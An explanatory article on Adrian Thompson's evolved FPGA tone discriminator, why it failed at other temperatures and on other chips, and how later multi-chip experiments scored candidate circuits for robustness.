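# Evolving FPGA circuits that work on several chips and at several temperatures

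## What was the original tone discriminator, and under what conditions did it fail?

Researchers in evolvable hardware, a branch of electronics, design circuits by artificial evolution. A program generates many candidate circuits, measures how well each does a task, keeps the better ones and makes altered copies of them, and repeats this until a candidate does the task well. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, ran this process directly on a reconfigurable chip and obtained a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or any components outside the chip. However, the circuit worked properly only near the temperature at which it had evolved, and it did worse on other silicon of the same type. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried to evolve circuits without these weaknesses by scoring each candidate on several chips kept in different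 conditions.

### The chip and the method

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which has a grid of small configurable units, called cells, and an on-chip memory whose bits determine what each cell computes and where it sends the result. A computer can replace one circuit with another any number of times by overwriting those bits, whereas the wiring of an ordinary chip is permanent. Each cell computes a logic function, whose inputs and output are high or low voltages standing for 1 and 0. An AND function, for instance, gives a high output only when both of its inputs are high.

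Thompson (1996) used a pre-release version of the Xilinx XC6216, which has 64 × 64 cells, in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. Each cell connects to its neighbours to the north, east, west and south. It can compute any logic function of two inputs, or act as a multiplexer, a switch in which one signal selects which of two others passes through. In each direction, the cell sends out either its own result or a signal that arrived from another side, so it can compute and pass signals between its neighbours at the same time. Because all the internal connections run one way, no setting of the cells can join two outputs together and damage the device, so a program can load random bits without checking them first.

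Those bits evolve. The string of bits that describes a candidate is called its genotype, and its fitness is a score for how well the resulting circuit does the task, which decides whether the candidate survives. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, follows Hugo de Garis in separating two ways of obtaining fitness. In extrinsic evolution, a computer simulates every candidate, and the experimenter builds only the final winner. In intrinsic evolution, the program loads every candidate onto a real chip and measures it there.

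A simulator models only some of a chip's physics, and it assumes that the components are arranged conventionally. Intrinsic evolution tests circuits on the chip itself, so small differences in cell speed, the closeness of two components or fluctuations on the power lines can all affect the measured behaviour. If these effects help, evolution retains them. Layzell counted this as an advantage, since such circuits may use silicon in ways that no simulator would reveal. But these physical properties are also the most likely to differ from one chip to the next.

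Thompson went further and left out the rules that digital designers follow, arguing that they exist for the designer's benefit. Designing a circuit on paper from its full physics would mean solving coupled equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it. Nobody can do that, so designers divide a circuit into parts, restrict how the parts may affect each other, and build upwards in layers. One common restriction is a clock, a regular timing signal that gives every part time to settle at a definite 0 or 1 before the next step. Evolution selects circuits only by their overall behaviour and does not depend on an understanding of how they work. Unconstrained evolution, in this sense, supplies no clock, permits feedback loops anywhere and requires no division into modules.

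### The 1996 experiment

Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the array. He fixed the positions of one input and one output before the run and set all the unused cells to a constant value. Configuring the hundred cells took 1,800 bits, eighteen per cell, so there were 2^1800 possible configurations.

The tone discriminator's input was a square wave, a voltage that switches between high and low, at 1 kHz or 10 kHz. (For convenience, the equipment produced 1.042 kHz and 10.416 kHz.) The output had to stay at 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other. Thompson meant the task as a first step into signal processing, though he noted that such a circuit could decode binary data sent over a telephone line as changes of frequency.

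The task would be trivial with a clock. *Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson, 1997), an article in New Scientist, explains that a clocked circuit could count the ticks between one peak of the wave and the next, and would count ten times as many for the slower tone. A resistor and a capacitor outside the chip would also do, because they charge and discharge at a known rate. Thompson allowed neither, and many people expected the attempt to fail. The circuit had to rely on the chip itself, where a signal takes under 5 nanoseconds to pass through a cell (the propagation delay). One cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, some two hundred thousand times longer. A circuit could in principle build its own clock from a ring of cells that keep switching one another, but according to Davidson, Thompson reckoned that this would need far more than a hundred cells.

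The run began with a population of fifty random bit strings. After scoring all fifty, the program copied the best one unchanged into the next generation and bred 49 new strings to fill the remaining places. It chose parents by rank, so that the best string averaged twice as many offspring as the median one. With a probability of 0.7, it cut two parents' strings at the same point and joined the front of one to the back of the other. It also flipped bits at random, on average 2.7 of the 1,800 in each new string.

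To score a candidate, the program first reset the chip so that the previous circuit couldn't affect the result, then loaded the new bits. The equipment played ten half-second tones without gaps, five at 1 kHz and five at 10 kHz, in a new random order each time. An analogue integrator, a small circuit that adds up a voltage over time, measured the voltage at the output pin. It restarted from zero with each tone, so its reading at the end of a tone was in effect the average output voltage during that tone. Testing one candidate took about five seconds, and the whole run took two to three weeks.

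The program then combined the ten readings into one number:

```
fitness = (1/10) × | k1 × (sum of i(t) over S1)  −  k2 × (sum of i(t) over S10) |

k1 = 1/30730.746        k2 = 1/30527.973
```

Here i(t) is the integrator reading at the end of test tone t, with t running from 1 to 10; S1 is the set of five 1 kHz tones and S10 the set of five 10 kHz tones. A circuit whose output stays at 5 volts for both tones produces two nearly equal sums and scores close to zero. If the output is high for one tone and low for the other, one sum is large and the other small, and the score grows with the gap between them. The vertical bars discard the sign of the difference, so either tone can have the high output. Thompson thought it was good in general to accept more solutions as correct, because that makes one easier to find. The factor of one tenth only sets the scale.

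The constants k1 and k2 correct a flaw in the measurement. The integrator responded slightly differently to square waves of the two frequencies, so a useless circuit that passed its input to its output unchanged would have received a small positive score. Thompson chose k1 and k2 by experiment so that such a circuit scores zero. The two constants differ by less than 1%, but when both were set to 1, the population got stuck on the pass-through circuit.

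Averaging the voltage also gave credit for a slight tendency in the right direction, which selection could then enlarge. Thompson's earlier attempts, which recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logic 0 and logic 1, had failed. The formula does not include the temperature, the supply voltage or the identity of the chip, so a circuit could get full marks even if it worked only on the chip being used, in that laboratory and during those weeks.

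### From random bits to a clean output

No circuit in the first generation could distinguish the tones. The best one held its output at 5 volts regardless of the input and scored slightly above zero because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was copying its input to its output, with a fast ripple on the high half of the wave. By generation 650, its output stayed high for the 1 kHz tone apart from occasional low pulses, but it still copied the 10 kHz tone. By generation 1,100, the 1 kHz response was almost perfect.

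Then the population lost that behaviour. At generation 1,400 the best circuit's output was mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with very strange waveforms. These improved only gradually, and even at generation 2,550 they would, in Thompson's words, "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 2,800 the polarity had reversed, to low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, and the only remaining defect was rapid glitching during the 10 kHz tone. The oscilloscope showed the desired output at generation 3,500, and the last rare spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson saw no further change over the next thousand generations. He took the best individual of generation 5,000 as the final circuit, a choice he called arbitrary. Its output switched cleanly between a steady 5 volts and a steady 0 volts when the tone changed, with no perceptible delay.

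The odd waveforms seen during evolution were possible because logic gates are amplifiers. Each gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output normally ends up at one extreme or the other. Digital designers arrange circuits so that this always happens before the output is used. Thompson's circuits had no such constraint on their feedback loops, so intermediate voltages and exact timing could both affect the result. He therefore described the circuit as a continuous-time system of amplifiers, even though the chip was digital and the final output looked digital. In 1996 nobody knew how the circuit measured the length of a cycle, and the analysis that he and Layzell published in 1999 only partly explained it.

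### The cells that mattered without a connection

Thompson established which cells took part. He first traced every path of wires and cells that led to the output and discarded the rest, which left about half of the circuit. He then searched for the largest set of cells whose function outputs he could hold constant without harming performance. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it at 0 or 1, scored the circuit with a longer test than the one used in the evolutionary run, and released the cell if the score had dropped. Some cells in the top-left corner were hard to test because their individual effects were too small to detect, although their combined effect was clear. Thompson clamped these cells by hand and watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for stray spikes.

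After this search, Thompson put the working circuit at 32 cells. He claimed that a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon for the same task, though he conceded that a sufficiently clever designer might prove him wrong. Davidson restated this as fewer than a tenth of the components a human designer would need, a more definite comparison than any in the 1996 paper.

Thompson also found a few cells that he could not clamp without harming the circuit's performance, although no path led from them to the output. Clamping one of those in the top-left corner did only slight harm, causing stray pulses or a slightly slower response to a new tone. Clamping a cell at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit, even though the cell's function output was not connected to anything. Two of the working circuit's connections ran through that cell, but the clamp left them in place.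 These cells must therefore have influenced their neighbours by some route other than the normal wiring. Thompson suggested shared power-supply lines and electromagnetic coupling as possible routes, but tested neither. Davidson counted five such cells and wrote that the circuit "stopped working" when Thompson disconnected them. This overstates the effect of the top-left cells, because the circuit could still tell the tones apart without them.

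The finding gave Thompson a specific reason to worry about whether the circuit would work on other chips. The configuration bits don't specify influences that travel outside the wiring, so two chips with identical bits can still differ in how strongly one cell disturbs the next.

### Heat and cold

During evolution, the temperature of the chip's package was 31.2 °C, give or take 5 °C. To test the final circuit outside that range, Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a nearby 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a cool, breezy evening. At each temperature he fed in square waves from 0.625 kHz to 31.25 kHz and recorded the average output voltage over five seconds. The resulting frequency-response curve explains the failures better than a pass-or-fail result would.

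At 31.2 °C, the output was a steady 5 volts at 4.5 kHz and above, and a steady 0 volts at 1.6 kHz and below. Just below 4.5 kHz, the output began to pulse low for a small fraction of the time, and this fraction grew as the frequency fell. The two test tones lay well outside this transition band, one on either side.

A change of temperature moved the whole band of frequencies at which the output was unsteady. A rise of about 12 °C, to 43.0 °C, moved the band's upper edge from 4.5 kHz to above 10.4 kHz, so the output for the 10 kHz tone dipped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. A fall of about 8 °C, to 23.5 °C, moved the lower edge from 1.6 kHz to below 1.04 kHz, so the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time.

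Thompson did not find this surprising. The circuit's only time reference was the natural behaviour of its components, and resistance, capacitance and propagation delay all vary with temperature. When these change, so does the frequency that counts as fast. A clocked circuit avoids the problem because its designer sets the clock slow enough for every component to settle even when delays lengthen, so drift in the delays does not change the result.

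The direction of the shift is a little puzzling, though. Transistors settle more slowly when hot, so a timer made only of cell delays would measure a longer interval, and its band would move towards lower frequencies. The band of Thompson's circuit moved towards higher frequencies, which hints that its timing did not depend on cell delay alone.

The circuit's working range was very narrow by the standards of commercial electronics. Layzell gave it as ±5 °C and called it small, and Davidson compared it with the −20 °C to 80 °C over which microprocessors typically work. Those ten degrees are the range in which the circuit evolved and in which Thompson found it to work perfectly, but he did not locate the points at which it began to fail. They lie somewhere between 36 °C and 43 °C on the warm side, and between 23.5 °C and 26 °C on the cold side. At both extremes the circuit still separated fast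 tones from slow ones, but the dividing line had moved, leaving one of the two test tones on the edge of it. Thompson thought one could not reasonably expect more from a circuit that evolution had never exposed to other temperatures.

### Another region, and later another chip

Chips made to the same design differ slightly in their delays and capacitances, which engineers call process variation. Thompson asked whether his circuit had come to rely on the particular values of the chip on which it evolved. In 1996 he reported an indirect test, in which he loaded the final population, all fifty members of generation 5,000, into a completely different 10 × 10 region of the same chip.

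The fittest individual from the original region lost about 7% of its fitness in the new one. (Fitness measures a difference in average voltage, so this does not mean that the circuit misjudged 7% of the tones.) But another member of the same population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness there. Thompson let evolution continue in the new region, and performance was perfect again after 100 generations, compared with the roughly 4,100 needed in the original run. When he moved this new population back to the original region, the fittest individual again did worse, and a different one worked perfectly.

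It seems that a single configuration depended on the location where it evolved, while the population as a whole adapted easily to a new one. The population had converged genetically before fitness began to rise, but the small differences that remained among its members were enough to cover the differences between the two patches of silicon. This is only partly reassuring for an engineer, because a product that needs a hundred generations of tuning for each new location is still far from a design that can be copied from chip to chip.

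The test also leaves the original question open, because two regions of one chip share a piece of silicon, a power supply and very nearly a temperature, and two separate chips would probably differ more. Thompson and Layzell later put the circuit on a second, nominally identical XC6216 that had played no part in the evolution, and it performed worse there too. That observation is qualitative, whereas the 7% loss, the near-perfect relative and the recovery within 100 generations all come from the move within the original chip.

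## How can tolerance of different chips and temperatures be made part of the fitness score?

Thompson ended the 1996 paper with a plan to remove this dependence on one chip and one temperature. He would take about ten XC6216s from separate manufacturing batches, so that they differed from one another as much as possible. Peltier heat pumps, which move heat when a current flows through them, would keep the chips at different temperatures, and the supply voltages would cover a range of permissible values. A program would load each candidate circuit onto all the chips, and the circuit's score would depend on how well it performed under all of these conditions. Because the chips can run at the same time, testing a circuit on ten of them takes no longer than testing it on one.

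Thompson based the plan on two results of the original run. The circuit tolerated the temperatures at which it had evolved, and the population recovered quickly on a new patch of silicon. He thought there was good reason to believe that one could make it "easier for evolution to generalise than to specialise", but he didn't give the reason. It may be that a circuit relying only on what the chips have in common needs just one mechanism, while a circuit that works differently on each of ten chips has to fit ten mechanisms into a hundred cells.

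However, the temperature result is weaker evidence than it seems. Both test tones started well clear of the unsteady band, so a drift of a few degrees may only have narrowed the gap, even if selection had not favoured tolerance.

Thompson also warned that success was not certain, because he could not expose the circuits to every combination of conditions. Ten chips, each at three temperatures and three voltages, make ninety combinations. Even if all ten chips ran at once and could change temperature instantly, testing each candidate at nine settings per chip would turn a run of two to three weeks into one of 18 to 27 weeks. Under the plan, each chip stays at its own temperature, so a candidate is tested under about ten of the possible combinations.

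### Other routes to tolerance

Conventional designers make circuits tolerant by following design rules. Gordon and Bentley explain in *On Evolvable Hardware* that if a digital design keeps to the manufacturer's timing limits, the manufacturer guarantees its behaviour over a stated range of conditions, and the design carries over from chip to chip. Evolution can follow the same rules. Researchers at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, evolved logic circuits in a simulator and banned feedback, so no candidate could rely on the timing of the simulated gates. But rules like these exclude the unclocked feedback loops that Thompson wanted evolution to explore. Gordon and Bentley argue that where nobody knows what tolerant circuits have in common, evolution has to infer it from examples.

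Evolution may produce some tolerance without any change to the fitness score. Thompson (1995), in *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, gave the 5-bit string 00000 a fitness of 10 and the string 11111 a fitness of 9. Strings one, two or three bits away from 00000 scored zero, while the five strings one bit away from 11111 scored 5. He started whole populations at 00000, and after 200 generations they had nearly always moved to 11111, because mutation constantly produces neighbours of the best string and only the neighbours of 11111 scored above zero. On larger random problems, a single mutation reduced the fitness of evolved solutions by 5% less, on average, than it reduced the fitness of equally fit solutions that he had found by exhaustive search.

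This effect is small and applies to faults that resemble mutations, such as a memory bit stuck at the wrong value. Heat differs from a mutation because it changes every cell a little, while a mutation usually changes one cell a lot. Thompson advised inflicting faults unlike mutations on the candidate circuits during testing, so that tolerance becomes an explicit part of the task. The 1996 plan applies the same idea to chips, temperatures and voltages.

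Another option is to drop the requirement that a single circuit work everywhere. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) described hardware that redesigns and reconfigures its circuits during operation, for missions that may meet temperatures below −220 °C or above 470 °C. Such a device has to carry the means to evolve and test circuits. In Thompson's set-up, at five seconds a candidate, the 100 generations needed to recover in a new region of the chip would have taken about seven hours.

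### The operational envelope

A circuit's robustness is defined relative to an operational envelope, the stated set of chips, temperatures, supply voltages and other conditions in which it must work. According to Gordon and Bentley, Thompson built his envelope from seven factors that had affected the original tone discriminator: temperature, power supply, fabrication variations, packaging, electronic surroundings, output load and position on the FPGA. A clock, if the circuit has one, is another factor.

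Process variation comes from small differences in the dimensions and electrical properties of the transistors. These differences change how much current a transistor passes, and therefore how quickly a cell can charge the wire to the next one. They also shift the input voltage at which a gate switches. If a whole chip is slow, all its delays lengthen roughly in proportion, and a circuit that depends only on which of two signals arrives first may be unaffected. Differences between neighbouring cells are more dangerous to such a circuit because they can reverse the order in which the signals arrive. Experimenters can't set process variation as they can temperature, so they have to collect different chips. Chips from one batch tend to be alike, which is why Thompson asked for separate batches.

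Temperature affects all the cells together, though not always equally, since busy parts of a chip run hotter. In a chip like the XC6216, heat reduces the current that transistors pass and raises the resistance of the metal wires, so delays lengthen. Heat also shifts switching voltages and makes charge leak faster from any point that no transistor is holding high or low.

A higher **supply voltage** shortens delays and a lower one lengthens them, so a low voltage can add to the effect of heat. The supply voltage also affects the 1996 score directly, because the score is based on the average output voltage and a high output is close to the supply voltage. Unless the experimenter corrects for this, a perfect circuit will score 5% less on a 4.75-volt supply than on a 5-volt one.

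Moving the circuit to another **position** on the chip gives it different cells, neighbours and routes to the pins. Testing this condition requires no extra chip. The 64 × 64 array has room for 36 separate 10 × 10 squares. One such move had already somewhat reduced the original circuit's fitness.

The **output load** is whatever the output pin drives, such as a long wire or the input of another chip. A heavier load takes longer to charge, so the output changes more slowly, and if the load draws a steady current, the output voltage sags. The FPGA has a buffer between the cells and the pin, which shields the cells from most of these effects. But the buffer draws current from the chip's power supply, and the resulting disturbance can reach cells not directly connected to the output. Packaging and electronic surroundings also act indirectly, because the package affects how fast heat escapes and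 nearby circuits add electrical noise.

A **clock** from outside the evolved cells can make it easier for a circuit to tolerate changes in the other conditions. A quartz oscillator typically keeps its frequency to within a small fraction of a percent, while cell delays can vary by tens of percent across chips, temperatures and voltages. A circuit that counts clock ticks therefore has a time reference that hardly depends on its own silicon. The envelope must then state the clock's frequency and how far it may vary. It should also allow the input tone to begin at any point in the clock cycle, because a circuit could otherwise rely on one alignment. An evolved circuit might not use the clock, and it can still contain feedback loops that run at their own speed.

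### From several scores to one

The program needs a single number to rank the candidates, and Thompson did not say in 1996 how he would obtain it from ten chips. Two obvious choices are the mean and the minimum:

```
mean    = (f1 + f2 + ... + fn) / n
minimum = the smallest of f1, f2, ..., fn
```

Here n is the number of chips, and f1, f2 and so on are the candidate's scores on each chip, scaled from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect).

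The scores have to be comparable before either formula makes sense. Each chip may need its own calibration constants, just as the original experiment needed k1 and k2 for its two tones. The absolute value in the 1996 formula also causes a problem, because it allows a perfect score whichever tone produces the high output. If the program applies it to each chip separately, a candidate can score perfectly with a high output for 1 kHz on one chip and for 10 kHz on another. Anyone using such a circuit would first have to check which tone gives the high output on their chip. The program should therefore either fix the polarity in advance or require the same polarity on every chip.

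Suppose one candidate scores 0.95 on three chips and 0.20 on a fourth, while another scores 0.70 on all four. The first has the higher mean (0.76 against 0.70), but the second has the higher minimum (0.70 against 0.20). The 1996 algorithm chose parents by rank, so using the mean or the minimum as the fitness score would determine which candidate had more offspring.

If fitness is the mean score across chips, a gain of 0.05 on each of three chips offsets a loss of 0.15 on the fourth, and such changes can accumulate over generations until the circuit is useless on the fourth chip. Using the minimum score prevents this, because fitness is then the score on the worst chip. The minimum suits a circuit that has to work under every condition in its operating range, since a customer who owns the fourth chip gets no benefit from the other three.

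The minimum score is more sensitive to noise than the average, though. If a circuit is equally good on every chip and each score has independent, normally distributed noise of the same size, averaging over four chips reduces the noise's standard deviation to 50% of its single-chip value, while taking the minimum reduces it to about 70%. With ten chips, the figures are about 32% and 59%.

Noise also lowers the minimum, especially for candidates that score about the same on every chip, because any of their chips may happen to give the lowest reading. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the candidate with four scores of 0.70 will have an average minimum of about 0.65. A rival that scores 0.68 on one chip and 0.95 on the others will average 0.68 and rank higher, even though its lowest true score is worse. Longer tests reduce the problem, but halving random noise takes four times as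 much testing, which would have stretched the original run to between eight and twelve weeks. Thompson thought tests should be just accurate enough to keep noise from swamping the small improvements on which evolution depends, but he did not know whether tests shorter than five seconds would have worked.

Using the minimum is even harder at the start of a run, because almost every candidate fails on every chip. If a mutation raises the score on one chip out of ten from 0 to 0.04, the minimum stays at 0, so selection does not favor the improved candidate. The mean rises, but only by 0.004, which noise may well hide. Thompson had earlier met a similar problem on a single chip, when he tried and failed to score candidates by the logic threshold alone.

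There are three ways around this problem. The program can use the mean at first and switch to the minimum once most candidates work on most chips. It can also add the mean and the minimum together, so that an early gain on one chip still raises the score. With equal weights, the uneven candidate above scores 0.48 and the even one 0.70. Or the run can begin with circuits that already do the task on one chip, which is what Thompson later did, according to Gordon and Bentley. Evolution then doesn't have to discover tone discrimination and tolerance together, but the search starts with circuits that may depend heavily on the first chip.

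### Which conditions to test, and which to hold back

Testing each candidate under a few random conditions saves time, but makes its score depend partly on luck. Thompson considered this approach in 1995 for faults in an evolved robot controller. If only a few faults do serious damage, the highest scores often go to candidates that happened not to meet them, and this noise slows evolution. Testing every condition also takes a long time. Thompson tested one finished controller against its 32 possible memory faults with sixteen 90-second runs per fault, a total of almost 13 hours.

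Thompson suggested borrowing a method from Danny Hillis, who had evolved sorting networks (fixed sequences of comparisons that put numbers in order) alongside a second population of test cases. Test cases scored well when they exposed flaws in the networks, so testing concentrated on whatever the current networks did badly. Thompson saw a danger that the two populations would keep adapting to each other in cycles without making progress. The method suits faults better than temperatures, because a computer can switch an emulated fault on or off at once, while a chip takes time to warm up.

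A more practical shortcut is to test at the edges of the envelope and hope that the inside takes care of itself. The original discriminator shows why this might work, since cold spoiled its response to one tone and heat its response to the other. If the unsteady band always moves in the same direction as the temperature rises, then a circuit that handles both tones at the coldest and hottest settings must also handle them at every temperature in between. (Thompson measured only three temperatures, so the "if" matters.)

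Engineers use similar reasoning when they check a conventional chip at its "corners", the combinations of extreme conditions. Delays are longest in a slow chip at high temperature and low voltage, and shortest in a fast chip at low temperature and high voltage. If only overall speed matters, these two corners cover everything between them. If each condition has its own effect, every combination of extremes is a separate corner, so six conditions with two extremes each give 64 corners.

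A circuit that works at both ends of the temperature range may still fail in between if its behaviour does not change steadily across the range. A circuit with several feedback loops might work only when their delays stand in certain ratios, and it could satisfy those ratios at 0 °C and at 60 °C but not at 30 °C. It might also work in one way when hot and another when cold, with a gap in the middle where neither works. Selection at the two ends would not help remove the gap. Gordon and Bentley make the same point about Thompson's later experiment, which kept its chips at the limits of the envelope and so could not guarantee that circuits would work under the conditions inside it. They also mention Julian Miller's unsuccessful attempt to obtain general logic circuits from a limited set of input test cases. A logic function has no reason to vary smoothly from one input to the next, so a circuit's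 results on the tested cases may not predict its results on the others.

This reasoning is weakest for process variation, which has no simple pair of extremes. A hundred cells can each be a little fast or a little slow, in a vast number of patterns, and ten chips sample only ten of those patterns in any one region. The plan also ties each chip to one temperature. If chip 3 is always the cold one, a circuit may come to depend on something peculiar to chip 3, and the fitness score will never reflect how the circuit behaves when that chip is hot.

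The experimenter can check the final circuit by testing it under held-out conditions, which are chips, temperatures or voltages never used during its evolution. Testing at a temperature halfway between the extremes would show whether the circuit fails there. Heating the chip that had always been cold during evolution would separate the effect of the chip from that of the temperature. Testing on a new chip would show whether the circuit relies on something that the chips used in evolution happened to share.

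Testing a circuit on one new chip proves little, because a circuit that fails on half of all chips will still pass half the time. If it works on five chips drawn at random, we can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 45% of chips. Ten successes lower that limit to about 26%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 chips without a failure.

The experimenter must also choose the circuit before looking at the held-out results. When Thompson moved his 1996 population to a new region, a different member performed best. Choosing that circuit for its score in the new region makes the region part of the selection, so the score no longer predicts how the circuit would do in a third region.

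## What did the first multi-chip experiment, in 1998, do and find?

Thompson first tried the plan with five chips instead of ten, and had partial success. He presented the work at a conference on evolvable systems in Lausanne in September 1998. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists his twelve-page paper, *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, under *2. ICES 1998*. Gordon and Bentley briefly describe the experiment's design and overall result second-hand, but give none of the individual measurements.

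### Five chips at the limits

Thompson's apparatus, the Evolvatron, tests each candidate circuit on several FPGAs kept in different conditions. In this experiment he used five FPGAs and held them at the limits of the operational envelope, the range of conditions in which the circuit had to work. Gordon and Bentley list the seven factors that defined the envelope, but do not give each chip's temperature, supply voltage, manufacturer or package. These details matter because a circuit that tolerates a temperature range of 20 °C is much less useful than one that tolerates a range of 80 °C.

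Five chips are also too few to show which factor causes a failure. If a circuit fails on a chip that is hot, runs at a low voltage and has an unusual package, its score does not show which of the three caused the failure. Separating the effects of seven factors with two settings each takes at least eight combinations, even if the factors do not influence one another. The experimenter can still find the cause afterwards by changing one condition at a time on the failing chip. The cause does not matter for evolution itself, because selection uses only the score.

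Gordon and Bentley point out that the pressure towards robustness came from the conditions in which the candidates were tested and was not specified directly in the fitness function. They call this a weak bias, meaning that selection favours tolerant circuits but does not exclude the others. A ban on feedback is a strong bias, since no candidate can break it. The weak bias let evolution keep using feedback loops and intermediate voltages, but it also meant that a run could end with a circuit that was only partly robust.

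### Starting from the old population

Thompson took the final population of the earlier tone-discriminator experiment and let it evolve further on the five chips.

Gordon and Bentley describe why Thompson expected search to remain effective in this old population, even though its members had become nearly identical long before. According to the traditional theory of evolutionary computation, search is no longer effective once a population has converged. But many mutations are neutral, meaning that they change the bits without changing the score, and a population can drift through a long series of them until it comes within reach of an improvement. Thompson used a higher mutation rate than usual to exploit this, and an analysis of the original run showed that the converged population had drifted to better parts of the search space.

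Moving to five chips may even help such a search. A mutation that makes no difference on one chip at room temperature could change the score on a hot chip or one with slower cells, so selection could then act on it.

The old population may also have contained useful alternatives. Layzell found that, in some kinds of evolved circuit, when a fault disables the best circuit in a population, another member often still works. Gordon and Bentley report his explanation that the population still carried remnants of an earlier and quite different design in genes that the current best circuit did not use. Something similar could explain why a different member of Thompson's 1996 population did best when he moved the population to a new region of the chip.

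The five-chip test required a single configuration to work on all five chips, so a population with one specialist for each chip would not have solved the problem.

### Could a circuit do this without a clock?

The circuits in the starting population had evolved without a clock. The 1998 circuits probably had none either, because Gordon and Bentley mention an external clock only for a later experiment, but they do not say so outright.

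An unclocked circuit has to measure time with components that drift, but telling a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone allows for a lot of drift. At its normal temperature, the original circuit gave an unsteady output only between 1.6 and 4.5 kHz. If drift scaled both edges of that band by the same factor, the band could rise by a factor of about 2.2 before its upper edge reached 10 kHz, or fall by a factor of about 1.6 before its lower edge reached 1 kHz. The circuit could therefore tolerate its timing varying by a factor of about 3.5 between the two extremes.

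Cell delays typically vary by much less than this, perhaps by tens of percent. The original circuit failed because its band was far more sensitive than cell delays are. Warming the chip by about 12 °C raised the band's upper edge by a factor of more than 2.2. A robust circuit therefore needed only a time reference that drifted about as little as ordinary cell delays do, or a band that started nearer the middle of the gap.

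### "Four out of five cases"

Gordon and Bentley report that "a level of robustness" evolved in four out of five cases. They do not explain what a case is, and the meaning of the result depends on that.

If the cases are the five chips, which seems likelier because the numbers match, then the final circuit worked acceptably on four of them but not the fifth. That would be a large improvement on a circuit evolved on one chip at one temperature, but it would still fail the stated requirement to work throughout the envelope. The outcome would also depend on how Thompson combined the scores, which Gordon and Bentley don't report. A circuit that is perfect on four chips and useless on the fifth has a mean score of 0.8 and a minimum of 0, so evolution could have produced it as the final circuit only if Thompson used the mean.

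If the cases are separate evolutionary runs, four of the five runs produced a robust circuit. That would be better evidence that the method can be repeated, but with only five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is wide, from about 28% to over 99%. It would also still be unclear how many chips each successful circuit worked on.

On either reading, the figure is not evidence about new chips, because the five FPGAs were used in selection. Gordon and Bentley report no test on a sixth chip or at a temperature between the extremes. They also give no scores for the starting population on the same five chips, so readers can't calculate how much the extra evolution improved it.

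### Why it may have worked at all

Gordon and Bentley found it interesting that this approach succeeded for operating conditions when it had failed for logic inputs. Julian Miller and his colleague Thomson (not Adrian Thompson) had tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, testing the candidates on only some of the 64 possible inputs, but no general multiplier evolved. Using a new random set of inputs in every generation did not help, which suggests that the population lost its adaptations to one set when the next replaced it. The Evolvatron avoids this problem if every candidate is tested on all five chips, because a circuit cannot then adapt to one condition while losing its ability to work in another unnoticed.

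Gordon and Bentley concluded that the evolutionary algorithm and the architecture of Xilinx's 6200 series chips appeared to favour circuits that generalise across conditions. This is hard to accept on the evidence of one experiment. The multiplier work used a different task and ran in simulation, so comparing it with this experiment can't show that the chip or the algorithm made the difference.

The task seems to me a more likely explanation. Miller and Thomson had more success with circuits that compute square roots, where evolution sometimes found acceptable solutions from an incomplete set of inputs when the missing inputs tested only the low-order bits, which contributed little to the score. An approximate square root is still useful, but a multiplier that gets some of its products wrong is faulty. Tone discrimination is closer to the square root, because the dividing line between fast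 and slow can move a long way without changing the answer for either tone.

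## Did the experiment published in 2000 produce a robust circuit?

The next experiment produced a circuit that told the two tones apart on all four of the chips used in its evolution, reportedly at any temperature from −27 °C to 60 °C. The original tone discriminator had failed after a temperature change of about ten degrees. But the new circuit also had a clock available, which may explain part of the improvement.

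Thompson and Layzell presented the experiment in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* at a conference on evolvable systems in Edinburgh in April 2000. Two later sets of lecture slides describe it in more detail than Gordon and Bentley do. One is from *Electronic design with evolutionary algorithms*, a talk by Alain Girault, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA. The other is *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design* (2009), which the students Silva and Floriano presented for a course at the University of São Paulo. Girault describes the search procedure more precisely but leaves out a part of the score that Silva and Floriano include.

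### Four chips and an optional clock

The experiment used the same task as in 1996 and the same space for the circuit, a 10 × 10 area of the XC6216's 64 × 64 cells. This time, the program loaded each candidate circuit onto four XC6216 chips and tested all four chips at the same time.

Girault says the four chips were at four different temperatures, but he does not give the temperature of each. The coldest and hottest chips may have been at about −27 °C and 60 °C, the ends of the range he reports for the final circuit. Gordon and Bentley say the test conditions came from the operational envelope Thompson had drawn up for the 1998 experiment. Neither they nor the two sets of slides give the chips' supply voltages, packages or output loads. If each chip stayed at one temperature throughout, circuits were tested during evolution on only four of the sixteen possible pairings of chip and temperature.

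The main change to the circuit's resources was a 6 MHz clock signal. Each cell of an XC6216 contains a flip-flop, a one-bit memory that copies its input when the clock ticks and holds that value until the next tick. Silva and Floriano explain that evolution could change whether each cell was synchronised with the clock, so a candidate circuit could use the clock in all, some or none of its cells. The final circuit used the clock.

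Thompson had written in 1996 that a clock would make the task trivial. At 6 MHz, the high half of a 1 kHz wave lasts about 3,000 ticks and the high half of a 10 kHz wave about 300. A circuit can tell the waves apart by counting ticks, and heating the chip hardly changes the counts. The clock removed the most obvious reason for the 1996 circuit's failure, but a candidate could still combine clocked cells with unclocked loops and fail when the loops drifted.

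Girault gives the clock frequency as 6 kHz in one place, which is almost certainly a mistake. A 6 kHz clock ticks every 167 microseconds, while the high half of each 10 kHz cycle lasts 50 microseconds, so about 70% of those halves would pass without a tick. He also describes a cell that switches back and forth at the clock frequency for as long as the input is high, which makes sense only with a much faster clock, such as the 6 MHz one that Gordon and Bentley describe.

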